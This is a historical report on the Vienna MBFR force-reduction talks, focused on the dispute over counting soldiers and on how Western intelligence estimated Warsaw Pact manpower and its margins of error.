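# Manpower ceilings and the data dispute in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks, 1973–1989

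## The Vienna talks: who met, where the limits would apply and what each side wanted

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks were negotiations between the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the Warsaw Pact over how many soldiers each alliance could keep in Central Europe. Delegates from nineteen countries met in Vienna from October 1973 to February 1989 and signed no agreement. From 1976 the main obstacle was a dispute over how many ground troops the Pact had in the region, which NATO estimated at over 150,000 more than the Pact declared.

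NATO, founded in 1949, bound the United States and Canada to the defence of Western Europe. The Soviet Union and its East European allies formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955, after the Western powers agreed to bring West Germany into NATO. The border between the two German states was also the front line between the alliances, with American, British and other allied troops stationed on one side and a large Soviet army on the other.

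### The reduction area and the participants

The reduction area, which NATO documents call the NATO Guidelines Area, covered seven states: West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in the West, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia in the East. Soviet troops in the Soviet Union and American troops in the United States were outside it.

The West Germans feared a treaty that would turn Germany into a special disarmament zone. NATO's *Alliance Approach to Negotiations on MBFR* (1973), the secret position paper for the opening of the talks, therefore insisted that the area under limits extend beyond the two German states. The allies also wanted it to exclude Scandinavia, the Balkans and the Mediterranean, where they judged the military problems to be different.

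Eleven states were direct participants, whose forces in the area an agreement would cut or limit. Seven were in the area itself, and the other four, the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union, kept troops there. Lellouche and Paolini (1989), in *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe*, reproduce estimates by the International Institute for Strategic Studies of the size of these forces in 1975.

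| Direct participant | Alliance | Home territory in the area | Ground troops in the area, 1975 (Western estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | NATO | yes | 345,000 |
| United States | NATO | no | 198,000 |
| Netherlands | NATO | yes | 78,000 |
| Belgium | NATO | yes | 63,000 |
| Britain | NATO | no | 55,000 |
| Canada | NATO | no | 3,000 |
| Luxembourg | NATO | yes | no separate figure |
| Soviet Union | Warsaw Pact | no | 460,000 |
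| Poland | Warsaw Pact | yes | 210,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | Warsaw Pact | yes | 155,000 |
| East Germany | Warsaw Pact | yes | 100,000 |

By these figures, about half of the Pact's ground troops were Soviet and nearly half of NATO's were West German, so each side had an obvious first target for cuts in the other's forces. Eight more states attended as "special participants", in effect observers: Norway, Denmark, Italy, Greece and Turkey from NATO, and Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary from the Pact.

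France, which had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, did not take part in the talks. Its government objected to any negotiation between blocs. French troops nevertheless remained in West Germany under an agreement between the two governments, and the London institute put French ground forces at 58,000 in its 1975 comparison. The allies decided that no measure agreed in Vienna could apply to these troops, but included them in internal calculations of allied strength. Decisions about whom to count could therefore change even the Western total by tens of thousands.

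Hungary's status was harder to settle. NATO governments had invited it as a full party, and many of them wanted to fight for its inclusion because Soviet troops withdrawn from East Germany or Czechoslovakia could otherwise move there. The Soviet Union replied that Italy would then have to be included as well. Preparatory talks opened in Vienna on 31 January 1973 and stalled within days over this issue. According to Reuters' *NATO and Warsaw Pact Countries Meet to Plan for Troop-Reduction Negotiations* (1973), the deadlock lasted three and a half months, until a nine-minute plenary meeting on 14 May seated Hungary as an observer. Western spokesmen called the arrangement a stopgap and promised to raise the matter again.

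The American government privately gave way on Hungary before the preparatory talks began. On 25 January Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would agree if the Soviet side wished to "exclude Hungary from the working group". The transcript is in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the US State Department's published diplomatic record. The CIA's *Force Reduction Talks Begin* (1973), a secret report from the week before the opening, described a lingering West European fear that the two great powers would settle the main questions between themselves.

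### Why the two sides agreed to talk

Brady (1981) wrote in *Negotiating European Security* that nobody involved in the preparations expected the talks to produce large cuts soon. The governments had other reasons for meeting, which differed from country to country.

In Washington the pressure came from the Senate. The Vietnam War was absorbing troops and money, and in May 1967 NATO announced that 35,000 American soldiers and a British brigade would leave Central Europe. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, campaigned for much larger unilateral American withdrawals. Negotiations allowed the Nixon administration to argue for delay, on the grounds that it could trade American troop cuts for Soviet ones. Brady notes that American officials also used this argument to discourage their allies from cutting their own armies while talks were in prospect. Most West European governments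 supported the talks mainly to hold off Congress.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, unexpectedly helped this argument. In a speech at Tbilisi on 14 May 1971, he called on the West to begin negotiating, just before the Senate voted on an amendment by Mansfield to bring troops home. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Force Reductions in Europe* (1973), an estimate prepared jointly with other American intelligence agencies, judged that the speech contributed to the amendment's defeat. Why he would have wanted that is unclear. American analysts guessed that Soviet leaders either already expected the amendment to fail or thought they would gain more by negotiating over American troops than by watching them leave. According to Lellouche and Paolini, Brezhnev was merely repeating what he had told his party congress in March. He may still have chosen the timing deliberately.

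West Germany had two motives, which were in some tension. The first was military. A committee of experts under General Adolf Heusinger reported in February 1967 that if American and British troops were going to leave anyway, negotiated cuts on both sides were the only way to keep the West from growing weaker relative to the Pact. The second was political and came mainly from Willy Brandt, foreign minister from 1966 and chancellor from 1969. His policy of détente, Ostpolitik, sought better relations with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany, and he and his adviser Egon Bahr saw troop talks as another way to achieve this. In 1969 Brandt's government accepted East Germany as a negotiating partner, which removed an obstacle that had blocked such talks since the 1950s.

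The Soviet government wanted a European security conference rather than troop talks, and had been proposing one since 1954. It hoped above all that the West would accept the post-war division of Germany and Soviet predominance in Eastern Europe. Western governments could therefore set conditions for attending, and NATO as a whole asked for troop talks. *A State of Peace in Europe* (Hakkarainen, 2011) describes how Brandt's government also used its consent to the conference as a bargaining chip for Ostpolitik.

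The talks took years to arrange. NATO ministers first invited the Eastern states to discuss troop cuts at Reykjavik in June 1968. Two months later Warsaw Pact armies invaded Czechoslovakia, where the Soviet Union then left five divisions, about 60,000 men. The Pact took nearly two years to answer the invitation formally, and its answer covered only "foreign" forces, which would have exempted the West German, Polish and Czechoslovak armies. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev agreed that the United States would help to prepare the European security conference and that the Soviet Union would in return join talks on force reductions.

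The CIA concluded that Soviet leaders were coming to Vienna because they regarded the talks as one of the concessions détente required, and that they had no wish to reduce their army in Europe. The CIA was judging from outside, and the joint estimate of January 1973 acknowledged that Soviet enthusiasm for the talks was hard to gauge. But the conclusion fits the slow Soviet response and the uses Soviet leaders had for their troops. Those troops faced NATO and also kept Communist governments in power in Eastern Europe, as the invasion of 1968 had shown. The Soviet side could hope to gain a smaller West German army, some American withdrawals and a good deal of quarrelling among the allies.

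Western aims were hardly more uniform. The Dutch government welcomed the talks as a way to shrink its army, and the West Germans hoped for cuts in theirs. The British, the most sceptical of the allies, thought the Soviet side would drag the talks out as long as it could.

### The quarrel over "balanced"

NATO's *Declaration adopted by Foreign Ministers and Representatives of Countries* (1968), the Reykjavik invitation, called for reductions that were "reciprocal and balanced in scope and timing". NATO held that the Pact had more troops in Central Europe, so "balanced" meant that the Pact must make the larger cut. Soviet negotiators understood this and had the word struck from the title of the negotiations during the preparatory talks. They maintained that the two sides were already roughly equal, so only equal cuts would leave both as secure as before.

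In return, Western negotiators got the phrase "associated measures" added, their term for the inspections, observers, notifications and exchanges of information that would accompany the cuts. The Soviet government had long opposed such measures. The official name became "Mutual Reduction of Forces and Armaments and Associated Measures in Central Europe", sometimes shortened to MURFAAMCE. Julian Amery, a British Foreign Office minister, used the full name in the House of Commons a week after the talks opened (Hansard, 1973), but NATO diplomats kept saying MBFR among themselves, and most later writers have done the same.

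Whether equal cuts were fair depended on whether the two armies were equal to begin with, and the delegations opened the talks without agreeing on that. *M.F.R. talks begin* (1973), a Reuters dispatch of 30 October in The Press, already reported NATO's insistence on unequal cuts "because the Communist nations have more troops in central Europe". The Pact had not yet published its own figures.

### The difference that distance made

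Withdrawals of equal size would have favored the Soviet Union, which could return its troops much faster. A Soviet division withdrawn from East Germany could come back by road and rail through Poland, while an American division would have to cross the Atlantic. *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, put the distance from American territory at 3,200 miles. West Germany's narrow territory and France's departure from the integrated command added to NATO's disadvantage.

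To compensate, the allies wanted the United States to keep the right to store tanks and other heavy equipment in Western Europe, so that in a crisis it would have to fly in little more than the soldiers. The Americans had already left equipment behind when they withdrew troops in the late 1960s, and they practised the return in annual exercises. NATO planners also considered asking the Soviet Union to disband the units it withdrew, place them in reserve, or keep them out of its western military districts. Greece and Turkey had a particular interest in such rules because divisions withdrawn from Central Europe might otherwise be moved closer to them.

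An equal ceiling in the reduction area would thus have affected the balance of forces only in the first days or weeks of a war. This gave NATO reason to care about exact numbers and to want observers who could report troops returning to the area. Soviet officials had less to fear from a modest Western surplus, and they saw the same observers as a restriction on their own army's movements.

### The terms of a troop limit

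An invented example can explain a few terms needed for the rest of this report. Two neighbours, Northland and Southland, agree that neither will keep more than 100 soldiers in a border valley. The soldier is the *unit of account*, the thing that an agreement counts and limits, and 100 is the *ceiling*. Northland states that it has 110 soldiers in the valley, which is its *declaration*, but Southland's scouts have counted 130.

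The two now need a *baseline*, the starting figure for the cuts. Northland must send home 10 men if the baseline is 110, or 30 if it is 130. The 20 men in dispute might be army cooks, whom Northland does not regard as soldiers. In that case neither side has lied or miscounted, and they disagree about the *counting rule*, the definition of who belongs in the total. But Northland might also be hiding 20 riflemen, or the scouts might have counted a platoon that left last spring. Southland cannot tell from the two totals which explanation is true. If the neighbours sign anyway and Northland withdraws 10 men, Northland will report exactly 100 soldiers, while Southland will count 120 and allege a breach.

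Each side in Vienna was an alliance, so limits could be collective or national. A *common collective ceiling* would limit each alliance's total and let its members divide that total among themselves. A *national ceiling* would limit each country separately. The Eastern states preferred national ceilings, chiefly because these would stop West Germany from enlarging its army whenever another NATO member reduced its forces.

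### Main dates

The Federation of American Scientists lists most of the main dates in its *CFE Chronology*.

- **June 1968:** NATO ministers invite the Eastern states to discuss force reductions.
- **30 October 1973:** The talks open in Vienna.
- **November 1973:** Both sides present their first proposals.
- **June 1976:** The Warsaw Pact presents figures for its own forces.
- **June 1978:** The Pact accepts equal collective ceilings in principle.
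- **December 1979:** NATO proposes a smaller first round of cuts.
- **April 1984:** NATO offers to put off full agreement on the figures until after the first cuts.
- **December 1985:** NATO proposes a first agreement without agreed troop figures.
- **2 February 1989:** The talks close.

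## Why the talks came to count soldiers, 1970–1975

NATO's early plans for force reductions covered weapons as well as men. Ministers of the allied countries, without France, met in Rome on 26 and 27 May 1970 and agreed on four principles, which NATO (1970) published as an invitation to the Eastern states. Reductions should not put either side at a military disadvantage, allowing for differences in geography. They should be reciprocal and balanced, as in the Reykjavik invitation. They should include "stationed and indigenous forces and their weapons systems". Stationed forces are troops on foreign soil, such as the Americans in West Germany, and indigenous forces are a country's own army at home. The fourth principle was adequate verification.

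The Rome guidelines did not specify which weapons would count, or how many tanks would equal a battalion of infantry. An American report on the meeting, quoted by the Office of the Historian, welcomed a text that looked serious while "leaving open the specific negotiating positions we might want to take". By November 1973 the allies were proposing a treaty whose final limit applied only to soldiers.

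### Early plans to limit weapons

NATO's military planners first tried to design cuts in matching units, but found no units that matched. NATO's *First Draft of the Working Group Report*, a secret paper from October 1970, explains that units with the same name differed from one allied army to another, and that Warsaw Pact formations differed from all of them. Pact divisions usually had fewer men than NATO divisions but more tanks and artillery, so exchanging one division for another had no clear military meaning.

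The planners turned to limits on totals. They estimated that the Pact led in the central region by 1.9 to 1 in personnel and 3.7 to 1 in aircraft. Across Europe they counted 36,000 Pact tanks against 11,000 for NATO and France. They thought NATO could accept a disadvantage of 2 to 1, and listed ceilings in order of priority. Tanks came first, at 10,000 for the Pact and 5,000 for NATO, followed by aircraft and then personnel, at 1 million for the Pact and 500,000 for NATO. Since the ratio in personnel was already slightly better for NATO than 2 to 1, this plan would have changed the balance mainly in tanks and aircraft.

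Following Italian and British papers, the planners suggested in the draft that negotiators should set the size of the forces that would remain and work out the cuts from that. The allies later applied this idea to manpower.

The most ambitious plan for limiting weapons came from West Germany. Helmut Schmidt, Brandt's defence minister, had his ministry's planners and a group of private experts draw it up. As Lellouche and Paolini describe it, the plan called for large cuts in offensive weapons to make a surprise attack harder. It also included short-range nuclear weapons and restrictions on troop movements outside the reduction area, and tied the troop talks closely to the European security conference.

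Washington rejected it. According to the same account, the American government wanted only a rapid agreement on the number of stationed troops, which would block Senator Mansfield's campaign to bring American troops home. James Linam, an American air force officer who had served with the US delegation in Vienna, gave the same explanation in *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* (1986), where he called the focus on manpower a direct response to Mansfield's amendment of 1971. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because American officials also wanted Soviet tanks removed and asked for this in 1973. They were unwilling to negotiate a general limit on weapons, which would have taken longer and restricted their own forces too.

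### The search for a formula

In July 1973, with the American proposal nearly ready, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet ground troops in the reduction area from 390,000 to about 460,000. *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a chapter of the State Department's published diplomatic record, quotes a memorandum in which two of Kissinger's staff, Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, complained to him that the data were "turning to jelly" just as a decision was due.

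The new figure made two of the options unworkable. One was a common ceiling for stationed forces alone. The United States would have withdrawn 34,000 men and the Soviet Union would have come down to the same level, which now meant a Soviet cut of 153,000 instead of 83,000. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt thought such a lopsided demand "ridiculous". The other option was to approach parity through equal percentage cuts, which would now have had to be 35 to 50 per cent instead of about 15, and would have required the United States to cut 60,000 to 100,000 men.

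Officials chose a ceiling on each alliance's total ground troops. As a first step, the United States and the Soviet Union would each withdraw 15 per cent. Counting whole alliances made the imbalance look much more manageable. On the figures NATO presented that autumn, Soviet troops in the area outnumbered American ones by 2.4 to 1, but Pact troops outnumbered NATO troops by only 1.2 to 1, mostly because the second comparison included the large West German army.

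Lord Carrington, the British defence minister, disliked the emphasis on numbers, and at the White House on 2 August he told Kissinger that his government preferred to judge forces by "combat effectiveness". Kissinger replied, "We need a formula." He had found that haggling with Soviet negotiators over particular figures became a test of endurance, whereas a principle they had accepted gave both sides something to work from. He had little faith in the opening offer, telling Carrington, "No Soviet negotiator can sell this to the Politburo." Under its terms, the Soviets would withdraw a whole tank army in return for the withdrawal of 29,000 Americans without equipment.

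The secret position paper that NATO adopted on 16 October included both views. It defined the common ceiling as approximate parity in ground forces, taking into account their combat capability in manpower, heavy weapons and deployment, but then added that the allies would not seek parity in heavy weapons. The paper thus kept Carrington's test in its wording, but the only figure attached to the ceiling was about 700,000 men.

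The figure of 700,000 came from the cut NATO was prepared to make. The allies had decided to reduce their own ground forces by no more than 10 per cent, from 777,000 men to 699,300, and to ask the Pact to come down to the resulting level. Nothing in the paper suggests that military planners had found that defence required 700,000 men.

The paper also openly aimed to minimize the loss of allied combat capability and maximize the loss on the other side. It therefore called for Soviet troops to leave in complete units with their equipment, while NATO would be free to choose which men to withdraw and to keep American equipment in Western Europe.

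### The proposals of November 1973

The Eastern states presented their plan on 8 November. Each side would withdraw 20,000 men by 1975, another 5 per cent of its forces in 1976 and 10 per cent in 1977. The first step equalled about 2 per cent, so the cuts totalled roughly 17 per cent. They would apply to foreign and national armies, to ground and air forces, and to nuclear weapons. Foreign units would take their equipment home, and national units would disband and destroy theirs.

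The Western plan followed on 22 November and covered ground forces only. In the first phase, the United States would withdraw 29,000 men, and the Soviet Union would withdraw a tank army of five divisions, with 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks. Each country would thus withdraw about 15 per cent of its ground troops in the area. In the second phase, each alliance would reduce its forces to the common ceiling of 700,000, and NATO's cuts would fall mainly on the European armies.

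According to Brady, the West submitted estimates that month of 925,000 ground troops for the Pact and 777,000 for NATO. Treating the Eastern plan as a single cut of 17 per cent makes it easy to calculate how each plan would change these figures.

| | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western figures, November 1973 | 925,000 | 777,000 | 148,000 | 1.19 to 1 |
| After equal cuts of 17 per cent | 767,750 | 644,910 | 122,840 | 1.19 to 1 |
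| After a common ceiling of 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

Cutting both armies by 17 per cent would leave the ratio of Pact to NATO troops unchanged and shrink the gap between them by 17 per cent. A common ceiling would remove the gap, but the Pact would have to cut 225,000 men, or 24 per cent, while NATO cut 77,000. The first step of the Eastern plan, a cut of 20,000 men on each side, would have raised the ratio very slightly, because 20,000 men are a larger share of the smaller army.

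If the two armies had started out equal, both formulas would have led to equal forces, so the choice between them mattered only if the Pact really had more men.

The formulas also differed in how much an error in the data would change the cuts. If the estimate of an army was wrong by 70,000 men, the amount by which the CIA had just revised its own estimate, a 17 per cent cut would change by 11,900 men. A cut to a fixed ceiling would change by the full 70,000, because it equals the starting figure minus the ceiling. For a discrepancy of 150,000 men, about the size of the one disputed from 1976, the changes would be 25,500 and 150,000. NATO had chosen the fixed ceiling, which would produce equality but depended most on an accurate baseline.

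In some respects the Western plan was a retreat from the Rome guidelines. Lellouche and Paolini point out that it left out air forces and nuclear weapons, and asked for the withdrawal of a Soviet armoured force without offering to withdraw any Western armour. It also set no limits on individual European armies. The West Germans had the most to gain from an agreement, but they had failed to win their allies over to their plan. They could not accept the Eastern plan, since it would have cut their army considerably and left Soviet reinforcements free to return by land.

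### The offer of nuclear weapons for tanks

American officials had expected from the start that they would have to offer more in return for the withdrawal of the tank army. On 18 July 1973 the Verification Panel, the White House committee that prepared arms control decisions, agreed to tell key allies that the United States would consider adding a "nuclear package" to its troop withdrawals. The allies formally made such an offer, which became known as Option III, in Vienna on 16 December 1975.

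Besides the 29,000 soldiers, the United States would now withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 Phantom aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs, and 36 launchers for Pershing ballistic missiles. In return the West still wanted the withdrawal of the 68,000 Soviet soldiers and their 1,700 tanks. Kissinger had told Carrington in 1973 that there were 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, which would make the warheads about a seventh of the stockpile. In the same month NATO proposed including air force personnel in an agreement, and negotiators later discussed a combined ceiling of 900,000 ground and air personnel.

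The European allies had agreed to Option III reluctantly because they feared that once some American nuclear weapons were under negotiation, the Soviet Union would ask for limits on all of them. In February 1976 the Eastern states came close to doing so, proposing equal cuts in nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles and a freeze on the rest. The State Department's *Index* to the American documents lists a Soviet proposal for cuts of only 2 to 3 per cent alongside the rejection of Option III.

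NATO kept the offer formally open for almost four years. *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Bowman 1985) records one further concession, in April 1978, when the West agreed that the 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks could come from any five Soviet divisions. This too got no serious reply. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe and, separately from any agreement in Vienna, to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads. The warheads were the main thing the United States had offered for the tanks, and it was now giving them up without getting anything in return. In Bowman's view the West had nothing left to bargain with on weapons, and it postponed the subject to a later round. For a first agreement, it now proposed reducing only soldiers.

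### How well soldiers measured strength

The best technical argument for counting soldiers was that it gave a single number for armies that were otherwise hard to compare. Linam thought manpower was the wrong unit, but acknowledged that soldiers are "relatively comparable", whereas tanks and aircraft vary widely in what they can do. Any ceiling on weapons would have needed rules for comparing an old Soviet tank with a new West German one, and perhaps for trading tanks against anti-tank missiles. NATO's planners had already failed to match divisions. In Bowman's account, Western negotiators of the 1980s gave much the same defence, saying they saw no fair way to compare equipment and had no agreed inventory to start from.

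Many governments also wanted to reduce the number of soldiers. A manpower limit suited the allies who hoped to save money and an American administration trying to resist Senator Mansfield's proposed troop cuts. It also left NATO free to store American tanks in West Germany, which an equipment limit would have restricted.

However, a count of soldiers left out much of the military balance. The International Institute for Strategic Studies' comparison for 1975, which Lellouche and Paolini reproduce, gives the following totals for the reduction area, excluding French forces. Its count of NATO troops is somewhat lower than NATO's own.

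| | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 925,000 | 742,000 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Tanks | 15,450 | 6,330 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Aircraft | 2,800 | 1,310 | 2.1 to 1 |

If both sides had cut their forces to 700,000 soldiers and removed tanks in the same proportion, the Pact would have kept about 11,700 tanks and NATO about 6,000. Manpower would have been equal, but the Pact would still have had almost twice as many tanks. NATO asked the Pact to remove 1,700 tanks, only 11 per cent of its total. The Eastern proposal included weapons, but its equal percentage cuts would have left the ratio of tanks unchanged.

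Sam Nunn and Dewey Bartlett of the US Senate Armed Services Committee made this criticism in a January 1977 report, which Bowman quotes. They were more worried about the Pact's firepower, readiness and mobility than about the difference in manpower. They called these three the "true pillars of success in modern war", citing the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. They wanted the talks to reduce Soviet firepower in the area, keep it from returning and give earlier warning of an attack.

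The defence analyst Phillip Karber argued that troop numbers had often been a poor guide to who would win. France fell in 1940, and Israel survived wars against larger armies. According to Bowman, the Pact's troops grew by 15 per cent between 1965 and 1980, while its major weapons grew by about 64 per cent. NATO's troops fell by 3 per cent over the same period, but its weapons increased by 22 per cent. Anyone tracking only manpower would have missed most of the build-up and thought NATO was slightly disarming.

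These figures are stronger evidence than the battles Karber cited. He attributed the outcomes to how armies were equipped, organized, trained and used, and a tank count covers only equipment. His examples show that simple totals of either men or machines can mislead.

Equal numbers might also not give equal security, because of differences in readiness and reserves. NATO had to defend a front of more than 700 kilometres with few reserves behind it, whereas an attacker could choose where to concentrate. Steven Canby, another critic whom Bowman cites, calculated that a ceiling of 700,000 would reduce the Pact from about 58 divisions to about 44. The Pact could still mass these against a few points, with some 25 more Soviet divisions available as reinforcements. Under the Western plan, European soldiers cut from the standing armies would join the reserves. Bowman thought this would hurt NATO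 more, because it relied heavily on its European members, while the Soviet Union could replace its allies' troops with its own.

A headcount also did not measure how fast withdrawn troops could return. NATO planned to compensate for the Atlantic crossing with stored equipment, but the troops would still have to come by air. According to Bowman, the negotiators proposed this plan when the United States knew little about its actual capacity to reinforce Europe. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon wanted enough airlift capacity to move 66 million ton-miles a day, and had less than half that capacity.

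Bowman and Linam, American air force officers writing after a decade of deadlock, took these points further than the case against counting soldiers required. They argued that NATO was short of troops and could hardly spare any. If so, the objection applied to reductions of any kind, and choosing a better unit to count would not have answered it. They are more convincing on the narrower point that a limit on soldiers could not by itself make a surprise attack much harder, though it could hold down the size of armies and give governments an orderly way to bring troops home.

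Soldiers were also difficult to observe, and in the early 1970s American intelligence officials argued against using them as the standard. In 1986 Linam recommended focusing on major weapons instead, arguing that they were easier to monitor and a better measure of combat power. He expected this to avoid the dispute over manpower figures, though he acknowledged that weapons might bring "a data issue of their own". The negotiations that eventually replaced the Vienna talks concentrated on weapons.

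## How Western intelligence estimated Warsaw Pact manpower, 1973–1984

NATO's opening figure of 925,000 Warsaw Pact ground troops came largely from a calculation by the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), because no Western government had counted the soldiers it wanted the Pact to withdraw. The agencies' analysts identified the Pact's military units and estimated how many men served in each.

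A treaty limiting standing armies required estimates of the Pact's peacetime strength, which Western intelligence agencies had little practice making. Before the talks, they had mainly wanted to know how strong the Pact would be in a war, after it had called up its reserves. They credited Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe with an estimated wartime strength and paid little attention to how many men those divisions had in peacetime.

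The most candid account of the work is "Beans and Bean Counters", a top-secret essay by an experienced analyst of the Pact's armies. It circulated with *Warsaw Pact Theater Forces*, a 1974 memorandum from the Director of Central Intelligence, who oversaw all the American intelligence agencies. The analyst recalled that few of the available assumptions about peacetime strength "were backed up by any decent evidence".

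### Building a total without a head count

Analysts first had to find the units. Bird and Bird's CIA-published history, *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, lists the main sources as satellite photographs, intercepted signals, secret agents, defectors and émigrés. A satellite could photograph a barracks or a row of tanks, but not the men indoors. The Director of Central Intelligence's *MBFR Monitoring Study* (1975), which tested how well American intelligence could watch the reduction area, therefore used a target list of units and installations, such as division headquarters, tank regiments and barracks.

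Next, the analysts assigned each unit an organization table, which lists the men and equipment a unit of its type should have in wartime. NATO used the same method. For a working paper of August 1973, it took its figures for Pact personnel from organization tables that the allies had agreed on, and it planned to amend the figures whenever the agreed data changed (NATO 1973).

Most armies keep many units below wartime strength in peacetime, so the analysts then had to assume a manning level, the share of wartime posts that soldiers filled. The CIA's *Manning Practices and Patterns in Soviet Ground Force Units* (August 1983) describes the three categories that American and NATO analysts used for divisions: 75 to 100 per cent of wartime strength, 50 to 75 per cent, and below 50 per cent. These categories were so broad that a division with 12,000 wartime posts could have anywhere from 9,000 to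 12,000 men and still be in the top one. Support units outside the divisions, such as missile brigades and signal battalions, had no categories.

The CIA put Soviet divisions in East Germany near the top of the scale, reasoning that they faced the greatest threat and were too far from home to call up reservists quickly. This was sensible, but it was an inference about Soviet planning. The study itself gives reason for caution, because even a full-strength motorized rifle regiment could have from 1,900 to 2,300 men, depending on its equipment and organization, and commanders seemed to have some freedom to move men between regiments.

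After the combat units, the analysts turned to support units and what they called overhead: defence ministries, military schools, hospitals, depots and administrative offices. Many of these had no distinctive equipment to photograph and no reliable organization table, so the analysts estimated their manpower as best they could. They then added the figures for all the categories together.

An invented army shows how the steps combine.

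| Part of the army | Wartime strength | Assumed manning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten divisions | 100,000 | 90 per cent | 90,000 |
| Support units outside the divisions | 40,000 | 70 per cent | 28,000 |
| Headquarters, schools, hospitals and depots | no reliable table | a judgement | 22,000 |
| Total | | | 140,000 |

A second analyst might find the same units but assume manning levels of 85 and 60 per cent and put the overhead at 16,500. The total would be 125,500, about 10 per cent lower. Better photographs would not settle the disagreement, because neither analyst has missed a unit.

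### The estimate of December 1973

About six weeks after the talks opened, the CIA and DIA's *Revised CIA/DIA Estimates of Warsaw Pact Manpower in the NATO Guidelines Area* (1973) raised the estimated total for the Pact's ground and air forces from 1,040,000 to 1,130,000.

| | Ground, old estimate | Ground, new estimate | Air, old estimate | Air, new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces | 460,000 | 460,000 | 56,500 | 60,100 |
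| East Germany | 100,000 | 90,400 | 12,000 | 38,300 |
| Poland | 210,000 | 219,100 | 25,000 | 60,500 |
| Czechoslovakia | 155,000 | 157,900 | 18,000 | 42,900 |
| Total (rounded) | 925,000 | 927,000 | 112,000 | 202,000 |

Almost all of the increase was in air and air defence personnel, and nearly all of it was in the East European forces. The agencies had previously accepted what they called a conventional belief that the Pact could run large air forces with very few support personnel. New information contradicted this, and a better method let them count men in supply and other rear services. They had also moved about 10,000 East Germans from the ground total to the air total, because Pact armies did not divide their services as NATO did.

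If the new air figure was right, the old one had missed about 45 per cent of the men. The Western proposal of November covered only ground forces, so the revision did not affect the cuts NATO was asking for. But it shows how badly an assumption about support personnel could distort a total, and the ground estimate rested on many such assumptions. Apart from a small change in air defence, the agencies reported "no basis for changing our current estimate" of the ground forces. They had found no new evidence, but they had not confirmed the old figure either.

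The estimate also left out 120,000 to 175,000 border guards and internal security troops. The wide range suggests that the agencies knew little about forces they did not have to count for the talks.

### The margin of error in men

In secret assessments, the agencies expected their figures for combat units and direct support to be accurate within 10 per cent. The possible error was 15 to 25 per cent for headquarters, rear services and higher-level support, and 25 per cent for national overhead. Soviet forces in the area had little overhead, because their ministries and academies were in the Soviet Union, so the agencies judged the Soviet total to be accurate within 10 per cent. They put the possible error in the overall totals at 15 per cent because the figures for the East European armies were less certain.

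These percentages become more meaningful when converted into men.

| Estimate | Size | Stated error | Possible error in men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ground forces | 460,000 | 10 per cent | 46,000 |
| East European ground forces | 467,000 | 15 per cent | 70,000 |
| All Pact ground forces | 927,000 | 15 per cent | 139,000 |
| All Pact ground and air forces | 1,130,000 | 15 per cent | 170,000 |

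The agencies gave no separate total for national overhead. A 25 per cent error would amount to 25,000 men for every 100,000 in that category.

The later dispute was over a gap of slightly more than 150,000 ground troops. The agencies thought their ground total might be wrong by as much as 139,000, slightly less than the gap. Adding their separate margins of error for Soviet and East European forces gives a smaller figure, 116,000, which assumes that both estimates were wrong by the full amount in the same direction. Independent errors would probably offset each other to some extent. By the agencies' own figures, ordinary estimating error was therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could explain a large part of it.

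The agencies did not say how likely the true figures were to fall within these ranges, and the recent record suggested that the ranges were too narrow. The estimate of Soviet ground troops that the CIA had abandoned in July was 15 per cent below the new one, but the agencies now allowed for an error of only 10 per cent in their figures for Soviet forces. They had more confidence in their December figures, however, because of the new information and methods.

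The margin of error mattered even more for the proposed cuts. Under a ceiling of 700,000, the Pact would have had to withdraw 227,000 men if the estimate of 927,000 was exact, but the 15 per cent margin meant the figure could be anywhere from 88,000 to 366,000. At the lower end, the Pact would have had about 788,000 ground troops, only 11,000 more than NATO's 777,000, and the Eastern claim of rough equality would have been nearly correct. The agencies did not think this likely, but it was within their stated margin of error.

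In the summer of 1973 the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, suggested reductions of 5 per cent. For Soviet ground troops this meant 23,000 men, half the possible error in the American estimate. According to a transcript in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, Kissinger's aide Sonnenfeldt objected in August to so small a cut, "especially if the margin of error is more than 5%".

### Rivalry in Washington

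The July revision had already ruined two of Washington's own options, as Odeen and Sonnenfeldt complained. The CIA had reported 70,000 "and possibly 120,000" more Soviet troops than it had thought. Officials used the lower addition; the higher one would have raised the Soviet force to 510,000 and made every formula even more lopsided. Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, remarked, "It will make us look like fools," when Kissinger's staff discussed on 23 July how to explain the new intelligence.

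During the first negotiating session in Vienna, the CIA, the DIA and a Pentagon task force all sent data to the American delegation, and much of it conflicted. An essay on bean-counting written for the Director of Central Intelligence calls the result "a considerable mess". The discrepancies forced the CIA and DIA to coordinate their figures, which they had rarely done willingly.

The agencies' habits differed because the DIA supplied military planners all over the world, who wanted figures consistent with its published lists. The CIA's analysts were freer to change a number when they found new evidence or a better method. According to the essay, the competition was useful because each agency could challenge the other, though it had at times led to "thievery, deceit and double-dealing".

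Officials working on the talks were exasperated by both agencies. The author complained that these officials blamed the wide margins on incompetence rather than a lack of information. Each new piece of evidence led to another adjustment and more complaints that intelligence could not get a simple count right.

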